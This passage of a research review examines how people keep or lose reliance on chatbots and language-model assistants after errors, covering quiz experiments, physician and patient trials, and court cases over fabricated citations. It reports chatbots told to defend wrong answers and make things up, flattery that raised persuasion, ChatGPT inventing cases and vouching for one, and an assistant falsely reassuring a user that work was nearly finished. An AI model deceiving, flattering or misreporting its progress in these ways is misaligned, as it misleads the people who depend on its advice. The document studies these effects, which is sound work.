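The 67% and 21% in Jones and colleagues' abstract both come from the third experiment, from students who talked to a chatbot and saw the correct answers, although the abstract presents them as findings "across 4 experiments". The abstract also gives 48% for a chatbot that was always wrong and 38% for one that was always right. Those figures come from students in the same experiment who talked to a chatbot without feedback. The difference between them could easily be due to chance, so it does not show that people prefer a bad chatbot.

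Roughly one in five people who feel sure they are right follow a chatbot after watching it fail four times, but among the unsure students in the first experiment, three in five did. The abstract alone might suggest that the lower figure applies to everyone. Much of the difference between sure and unsure people would exist without any advice, because unsure people change their minds more often anyway. The always-wrong chatbot raised switching above chance by about 21 percentage points in the first experiment and 18 in the third.

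The researchers found that the 21% in the third experiment was not significantly above chance, but it was about seven times the chance rate, and the group contained only about 50 people. The result is too uncertain to show that the chatbot had lost its influence.

Feedback affected people's responses to the good chatbot as well. When it finally gave bad advice, students who had seen it proved right four times gave up their correct answer 67% of the time, compared with 38% for those who had no feedback. A confirmed record of good advice therefore seems to have made people easier to mislead. This fits poorly with the researchers' conclusion that trust in chatbots starts high and is lost rather than gained. It seems that trust can also be gained, and it has more room to grow when people start out sure of themselves.

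The one-line hints, which gave the advisor no chance to argue, persuaded far fewer people than the conversations did, but people responded to the advisor's record in much the same way in both cases. Jones and colleagues take this as a sign that people learn how often the advisor is right, as they would with any other clue, and that the chatbot's arguments add to the influence it still has given its record. Among students who saw the correct answers, the share who accepted a wrong hint that contradicted them fell from 29% on the first question to 4% on the fourth, one of the sharpest drops in the experiments.

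### Chatbots and human advisors

In the fourth experiment, 263 paid American adults recruited online took advice from either a chatbot, now using GPT-5, or another participant. Everyone saw the correct answers, and the advisor had been right on either all or half of the first four questions.

The chatbot lost much of its influence after making two errors in four questions. On the final question, it persuaded 90% of people if it had a perfect record and 55% if it had been right only half the time. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. This resembles algorithm aversion, since errors reduced the chatbot's influence more than the human advisors'. But the chatbot had a large advantage when neither had erred, and even after two errors it persuaded slightly more people than a human advisor with a perfect record.

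Jones and colleagues suggest that people may think past behaviour predicts a machine's future behaviour better than it predicts a person's. Alternatively, the human advisors may have gained little from being right because they explained their answers badly. The researchers randomly assigned the advisors positions to defend, so about half the time the advisors had to argue against their original answer. Their messages were also only about a quarter as long as the chatbot's.

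The human advisors were therefore strangers rather than experts, so the results do not show that people would believe a chatbot over a doctor. According to the abstract, participants trusted chatbots more than people, by 83% to 65%, but these figures include conversations in which the advisor agreed with the participant from the start. On the final question, where the two always disagreed, the figures come to about 71% and 48%.

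To find out what made a chatbot persuasive, the researchers classified the tactics used in all 3,563 conversations. When the chatbot flattered someone in its first message, its odds of persuading them were about two and a half times as high. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference. Flattery also cannot be the main source of the chatbots' influence, because GPT-5 was still very persuasive even though it flattered people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

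In the first three experiments, students who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, while those who rated themselves as knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability were not. Experience protected the radiologists better, but they had years of practice at the task, whereas the students rated their own knowledge as "advanced" only 3% of the time.

### Honest mistakes and deception

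The chatbot, GPT-4.5, could have answered the questions correctly, but the researchers had instructed it to argue for the wrong answers and allowed it to make things up. Students who had seen it fail four times did not work this out. On average, they rated the likelihood that it had made honest errors at 5.7 out of 7, and the likelihood that someone had told it to mislead them at 5.9.

How people should respond to an advisor's errors depends on whether it is ignorant or deliberately misleading them. If it knows nothing about a question with two possible answers, they should ignore it. If it always picks the wrong answer on purpose, they can get the right one by choosing the opposite, even if the advisor agreed with their own answer. Outside a quiz, someone who believes a chatbot made an honest mistake might check its answers only on difficult subjects, but a chatbot working against them could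 mislead them on any subject where that served its purpose.

The students had some evidence that the advisor was deceiving them. An advisor who was guessing would get four questions in a row wrong only one time in 16, while a deceiver would do so every time. But if a student initially thought that one advisor in 100 was a deceiver and the rest were guessing, four errors should have raised the chance of deception to only about 14%. An honest advisor could also fail repeatedly on trick questions. In a pretest, only 19% of students got the hardest question right.

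The students' uncertainty was therefore reasonable. Jones and colleagues worry that people may see signs that an AI system's goals differ from their own, mistake them for innocent errors, and take too few precautions. Their experiments support the first part of this concern, since people could not tell the difference from the record. They did not test whether people would have resisted the chatbot more if they had known its goals were different. The earlier experiment, in which a partner led people into a hazard, suggests that they might have, because people who learned that the partner had knowingly taken the risk did not regain their belief in its goodwill.

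### How far these results apply

Three of the four samples were psychology students at one American university. Their questions had right answers and no connection to their lives, and nobody earned anything for answering correctly. People may think harder about a chatbot's advice when they have to live with the result. They may also become more suspicious over months of use than in five short conversations.

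The chatbots were also unusual, because OpenAI has since retired GPT-4.5 and few assistants are told to defend a false answer as persuasively as possible. Ordinary chatbots make mistakes without being told to, so they may defend them less effectively. They might also admit a mistake when someone objects. The chatbots in these experiments abandoned their position in 4% of conversations, even though they were told not to give in. When a chatbot contradicted someone and then gave in, that person ended up with the answer it was assigned only 8% of the time, compared with 71% otherwise.

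Unlike real users, the students also could not look things up. The results therefore measure how people weigh a chatbot's record and arguments against their own reasoning, rather than automation bias.

### Other chatbots that make mistakes

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, adapted puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. People could solve the puzzles themselves by thinking carefully. They could also consult a chatbot if they wanted, and hidden instructions made it right on some puzzles and wrong on others. Across three experiments, 1,372 people consulted it on more than half of the puzzles.

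In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong, compared with people working alone. If it had been right and wrong equally often, using it would have raised accuracy by about five points overall, so following it was not foolish in itself. But using it also made people more confident, even when it led them to a wrong answer.

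In the third experiment, half of the participants earned 20 cents for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, the share of wrong advice that people rejected more than doubled, from 20% to 42%, but they still accepted most of it. Because the same people received both the money and the feedback, the separate effects of the two are unknown.

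Money alone seems to have a smaller effect. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose details that rarely appear in online text, so the AI's answers were nearly always wrong. Participants could decline to answer. In two of the experiments, some people gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and everyone with access to the AI could choose whether to ask it for advice.

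| | First experiment with money, no stakes | With stakes | Repeat with reminders, no stakes | With stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times people asked the AI, of 6 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| Correct with access to the AI | 10% | 17% | 11% | 16% |
| Correct without access | 28% | 33% | 28% | 27% |

People kept asking for advice that made them less accurate, even when it cost them money. They apparently were not told after each question whether the advice had been right, so most could not have known how bad it was unless they remembered the film. Like the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, this shows that people can keep relying on an advisor when they don't see its errors. Marcoccia and colleagues also found that access to the AI nearly stopped people from saying they did not know. People without access declined to answer 36% of questions in the first study and 44% in a repeat, compared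 with 6% and 3% for people with access.

The people who bid to use a diagram tool in the experiment by Anthis and colleagues relied on it too little, whereas the students in the always-wrong group relied on their chatbot too much. In both groups, a worse record changed behaviour by less than it should have. They may have erred in opposite directions because their tasks differed. The students could accept an answer that the chatbot had already explained, while the bidders had to pay first and then write the instructions.

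### What people do after errors in everyday use

Surveys and interviews cover longer use than these experiments, but they rely on self-reports. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said that a chatbot's false statements had not changed their trust in it, 20% reported a small loss of trust, and 31% a large one. Some of those who reported a large loss had not known that chatbots make things up until they saw an example in the survey. One participant had become "a bit suspicious" but still used ChatGPT as much as before.

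People also judge some kinds of mistake more harshly than others. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), people said they would trust a chatbot more or less in future depending on whether it had shown bias, invented something or got a fact wrong. One person said a single mistake would not make them angry, but they would probably stop using the chatbot because they would expect another. These were reactions to imagined encounters. The two groups of experiments in which people could leave a chatbot out of their decisions suggest that most would be less strict in practice.

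*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) describes interviews with people whose use of AI changed little even after serious errors, as long as they felt it helped them do more. Rhonda, who runs a small business, asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It assured her several times that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She still valued it because she felt it had helped her achieve much more of her potential.

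Other participants said they had never trusted AI, so its errors could not break their trust. Continuing to use a chatbot after an error is not over-reliance if the chatbot is still useful and people check the work that matters. Rhonda could have found the problem much earlier by asking to see the slides.

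## Do the findings carry over to language-model assistants in clinics, courts and emergencies?

Language-model assistants are conversational systems, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that generate advice in ordinary language. Doctors consult them about diagnoses, lawyers about precedents, and patients about whether to call an ambulance. Mistakes in these settings can do more harm than in the earlier examples, where Rhonda had ten hours to repair her presentation and the students who followed a bad chatbot lost only a quiz question. Most of the evidence on how professionals respond to a faulty machine comes from older aids, such as cockpit alerts and programs that interpret X-rays. Newer trials show how doctors and patients respond to a language model's advice, but rarely what they do after learning it was wrong.

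### Physicians given wrong diagnoses

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

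| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages appear to cover all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the simple gap of 11.6 points in the reasoning score would be a gap of about 23 points on the other three. The top diagnosis also counted heavily towards the reasoning score, so the two rows are not independent evidence.

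The errors were subtle, but trained doctors should have been able to identify them, according to *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, MedPath's copy of the trial's registration. The physicians could also use conventional diagnostic resources (AEA RCT Registry, *Trust or Verify?*, 2025). They had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and no patient's health was at stake. Neither the published abstract nor the registrations mention the researchers revealing the errors. The trial therefore measures how physicians respond to wrong advice, as the mammography study did, not whether they keep following an assistant after learning that it has erred.

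*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. No group worked without it, so the trial cannot show that flawed advice was worse than none. Part of the gap between groups may reflect good advice that one group missed. The trial also had no untrained group, so the training may have helped, but not enough.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a coloured traffic light and an accuracy rating supplied by three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9.

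This result fits the earlier evidence that specific warnings work better than general ones, although the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. The ratings may also work less well outside the trial, because other models may easily detect an error that a researcher has planted but may make the same mistake when ChatGPT errs on its own. The physician would then see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis, much as one Patriot battery may have confirmed another's false report.

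### A hospital chatbot that left no trace in the notes

A much larger trial in working hospitals seems to suggest the opposite. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two Chinese medical centres to see a specialist either directly or after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot asked about symptoms, then wrote the specialist a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The 111 specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each report. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes when patients had used the chatbot alone, against 4.4 minutes without it.

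To find out whether specialists were simply adopting the chatbot's conclusions, Tao and colleagues tested whether a classifier could tell the two groups' clinical notes apart. It did little better than guessing. They also found no significant differences between the groups in history-taking, examinations, diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They call these results "compelling evidence" against direct adoption of the chatbot's output.

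That conclusion goes too far, because copying is hard to detect when the chatbot usually recommends what the specialist would have written anyway. If it matched the specialist's own judgment in 95 of 100 cases, a specialist who copied every report would change only five notes, and a classifier would struggle to notice. In the trial, the reports agreed with the notes more than 90% of the time when specialists had filled in the relevant part, but specialists left that part blank in about a quarter to a third of cases.

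Some specialists paid attention to the diagnoses. Of the 72 who found the chatbot useful for making decisions, 63 named its diagnostic suggestions among its most valuable features. They may have used these suggestions well, but the notes don't show whether they did.

The two trials are compatible because they measured different things. Qazi and colleagues planted errors and scored physicians' answers against the truth, whereas Tao and colleagues planted none and compared one set of notes with another. The same doctors could accept many wrong recommendations while a hospital's notes stayed unchanged on average. The specialists also had a better chance of catching an error because they could question and examine their patients, while the physicians had only a written case. Independent experts could check whether the specialists accepted errors too by identifying the reports that were wrong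 and counting how often the specialist repeated the mistake.

Doctors can also underuse a language model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians access to GPT-4 and others only conventional resources. Access did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed well by itself. Some physicians with access must have overlooked or rejected good answers, so a general instruction to distrust the model would not have helped.

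### Patients deciding how urgent their symptoms are

People without medical training have less knowledge to check an answer against. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, asked 600 people in Germany what they would do about symptoms that real patients had described. Participants chose whether to seek emergency care, see a doctor or treat the problem at home, then saw advice from ChatGPT or from Ada, a symptom-assessment app, and chose again.

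Ada's advice raised the share of correct decisions from 53.2% to 64.5%. ChatGPT's advice barely changed it, from 54.8% to 54.2%. The researchers did not plant errors or reveal any before participants gave their second answer. Participants were paid about half a euro, plus six cents for a correct final decision, and were in no danger.

An unchanged average could mean that people ignored ChatGPT, or that its good and bad advice cancelled out. Poor advice may be part of the explanation, since *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* found that the language models of the time did not help people who were unsure whether their symptoms needed medical attention. The experiment by Kopka and colleagues is therefore not evidence that lay people over-rely on chatbots or resist them.

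Kopka and colleagues also interviewed 24 people as they used the tools. Participants used them to gather and analyse information but made the final decision themselves. When recommendations contradicted one another, people tended to treat the problem as more urgent and see a doctor. That is sensible when a doctor is available, but someone who has to act before help arrives doesn't have that option.

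### Lawyers who filed false citations twice

Court orders show that some people have relied on a language model's output even after others challenged it. In Mata v. Avianca, a lawsuit against an airline, a New York lawyer used ChatGPT for research, and his firm filed a brief citing court decisions that did not exist. The airline's lawyers reported that they could not find most of the cases, and Judge Castel ordered the firm to produce them. The lawyer went back to ChatGPT, which generated fake opinions, and the firm filed them. In June 2023, the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty.

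The lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it said yes. He testified that when he could not find the case elsewhere, he assumed it was unpublished or hard to access, because he did not think ChatGPT could invent one. If so, the error was not yet visible to him in the sense used here, although he had strong reasons to suspect it. The judge also found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, so the second filing may have come as much from reluctance to admit a mistake as from trust in ChatGPT.

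In Lacey v. State Farm, an insurance dispute in California, a court-appointed special master told lawyers that he could not verify two citations in their brief. The lawyers accepted that the two were wrong and removed them, but did not treat them as a reason to check the rest, and the new version they sent him still contained other AI-generated errors. His order of May 2025 required their firms to pay about $31,000.

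The order also describes how one lawyer used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at another firm without telling them where the material came from. Text from a language model looks like text from a person, so people may rely on it without knowing that it came from a machine, whereas a pilot with a faulty alarm knows the warning is automated.

Neither case involved danger or a split-second decision, and both groups of lawyers could have looked up the citations before filing again. Like accident reports, the orders can't show how often this happens.

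### How language-model assistants differ from older aids

Unlike a cockpit alert, a language model can give fluent reasons for its verdict. This should increase reliance, particularly among people who cannot judge the reasons. Sánchez considers it plausible that confident prose worsens automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly. In the repeated-error experiments, the chatbot persuaded far more people than one-line hints did, but it both conversed with people and gave reasons, so the two effects cannot be separated.

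Seeing a model's reasoning doesn't seem to protect experts reliably either. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who saw a misleading answer from a model often kept their original diagnosis or did worse. Showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce this effect, although the estimates were very imprecise. The physicians tended to rate the misleading answers poorly, so some had apparently noticed a problem.

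Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians used a model's explanation to check their own thinking, while lay people were more likely to adopt the explanation as their own. But physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming a judgment, especially if it came with an explanation. The alien experiment found a similar effect for the order of advice.

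Conversation could either reduce or increase over-reliance. A user can ask an assistant for its sources or challenge a doubtful answer, which isn't possible with a warning light. The assistant may then correct its mistake or reaffirm it, as ChatGPT did when the New York lawyer questioned it. In the interviews by Kopka and colleagues, people trusted the tools more when the advice felt personal or the exchange felt social.

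Few trials test these effects, because most show people advice prepared beforehand. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* is an exception. It tested a voice-based system that made suggestions while physicians were still questioning a simulated patient. The paper reports a sign of over-reliance, but physicians who respond to suggestions during a consultation are not necessarily questioning the system about them.

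Language models also have a *wide scope*. An assistant that gets a train time wrong may still explain a contract well, so one error should usually change users' behaviour less than an error by a single-purpose alarm would. Some errors deserve more weight, however. An assistant that invents a convincing reference to a court case could also invent one to a medical study. The Berlin operators mostly learned to guard against the particular kind of failure they had experienced. Language-model users may do the same, but finding out would require an experiment that shows them an error on one subject and tests them on another.

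People have fewer chances to learn from errors that are hard to see. Dreher, Sauer and colleagues interviewed 17 trainee general practitioners in Germany for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026). Most had seen a language model give incorrect information, contradict itself or invent references, yet 15 of the 17 used AI at least several times a week. One pointed out that noticing a mistake takes "a certain amount of knowledge". Doctors often consult an assistant when they lack that knowledge.

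Those trainees may not have been over-relying on AI, since many said they formed their own opinion first and compared the output with guidelines. But three said that an answer had nearly swayed them too strongly, and interviews cannot reveal errors that nobody noticed. Liu and colleagues report that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to verify. This suggests that hidden errors increase reliance both because people do not learn that the assistant is unreliable and because they find the next answer harder to check.

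An alarm interrupts people, whereas most language-model assistants give advice that the user asked for. Someone who asks is often unsure, and unsure people are easier to persuade. Several of the German trainees thought general practitioners were especially tempted to accept an answer because they often work without a colleague to consult. But a user who has seen an error can also stop asking. Researchers will overlook this form of caution if they show everyone the advice or count only the answers people asked for.

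Omission errors also look different when users have to ask for advice. Nobody expects a chatbot to sound an alarm about a patient it hasn't been asked about, so the greater danger is an incomplete answer, such as a list of possible diagnoses that leaves out the right one. A doctor who works through the list may feel they have checked everything. This is an inference from how the tools work, and the trials described here did not measure it separately.

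Finally, people who consult a language model often have *time to consult something else*. This should reduce reliance on bad advice, but only if they use the time. The physicians in Pakistan had other resources and several minutes per case, and the lawyers had longer. Using a language model can also shorten the time people spend on a case. The Chinese specialists spent over a minute less with each patient when they had a chatbot's report, which left less time to discover that the report was wrong.

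### What probably transfers

Trials with physicians have shown that wrong advice from language models, like wrong advice from older aids, can mislead trained people who have the means to reject it. This is the best-supported parallel between the two. People probably need feedback with language models too, since participants in the repeated-error experiments learned to discount a bad chatbot only when they saw the correct answers. Forming an opinion before seeing the advice probably also helps, although it offers only partial protection.

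It is less certain that one visible error will make people check a language model more carefully for hours, as it did with the Berlin operators. A doctor may discover a chatbot's mistake only weeks later, and the doctor's next question may be unlike the one it got wrong. The habits that the German trainees described are encouraging, but nobody measured whether the trainees checked more after an error than before it.

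The staged-fire experiment is the weakest basis for predictions about chatbots. Many participants apparently never considered an alternative to following the robot, whereas someone who types a question into a phone has already stopped to think about what to do. Fear might still make that person accept a bad answer, but the experiment is not evidence that it would.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to combine a language-model assistant, an error that users can see, and real time pressure or danger. Jones and colleagues showed people a chatbot's errors, but in a quiz with little urgency. Qazi and colleagues set a time limit but do not report revealing the errors. In *Large language models in emergency medicine education*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) reviewed 53 studies of how to use language models in teaching the specialty. They warn about automation bias, but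 many of the studies were exploratory or descriptive. Their review also excluded research on clinical decisions that had no educational purpose, so it could have missed such an experiment.

The question matters in practice because, in research cited by Fan and colleagues, publicly available chatbots left out essential details of resuscitation guidelines or gave potentially harmful advice.

Researchers could run the experiment safely with emergency-medicine trainees and a patient simulator, a manikin whose condition changes in response to treatment. In each case, trainees would state their own plan before a language-model assistant recommended the next step, so that researchers could calculate a switch rate. The correct protocol would always be within reach.

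During a few practice cases, half the trainees would see only good advice. The others would also see the assistant recommend a wrong dose, and an instructor would immediately use the protocol to show them the error. Everyone would then treat a new patient, with either one or ten minutes to decide. The assistant's advice would be right for half the trainees in each group and wrong for the rest. Another group could get the same advice as a one-line alert, to test whether the model's fluent explanations make a difference.

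Researchers should record whether trainees open the protocol and whether they follow the advice. If trainees who have seen the error reject more wrong advice than those who have not, but still accept good advice, they have learned to check. If they also reject more good advice, they have become averse to the assistant. If they show the first pattern when they have ten minutes but neither pattern when they have one, time pressure has stopped them from using what they learned.

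Such a study would need to be large. Suppose seeing the error cuts acceptance of wrong advice from 50% to 30% when trainees have ten minutes, but has no effect when they have one minute. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference in effect, researchers would need about 190 trainees in each of the four groups that get wrong advice, or roughly 760 people, not counting those who get good advice. Testing each trainee on several patients would reduce the number, but each new case would give them another chance to learn about the assistant.

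The simulator would put people under real time pressure but not in real danger. For lay people, researchers could add a threatening scene in virtual reality and have them ask an assistant on a simulated phone for directions out of a building. The assistant should give directions only when asked, because unprompted directions would recreate the situation with the robot in the hallway instead of testing how people use a chatbot.
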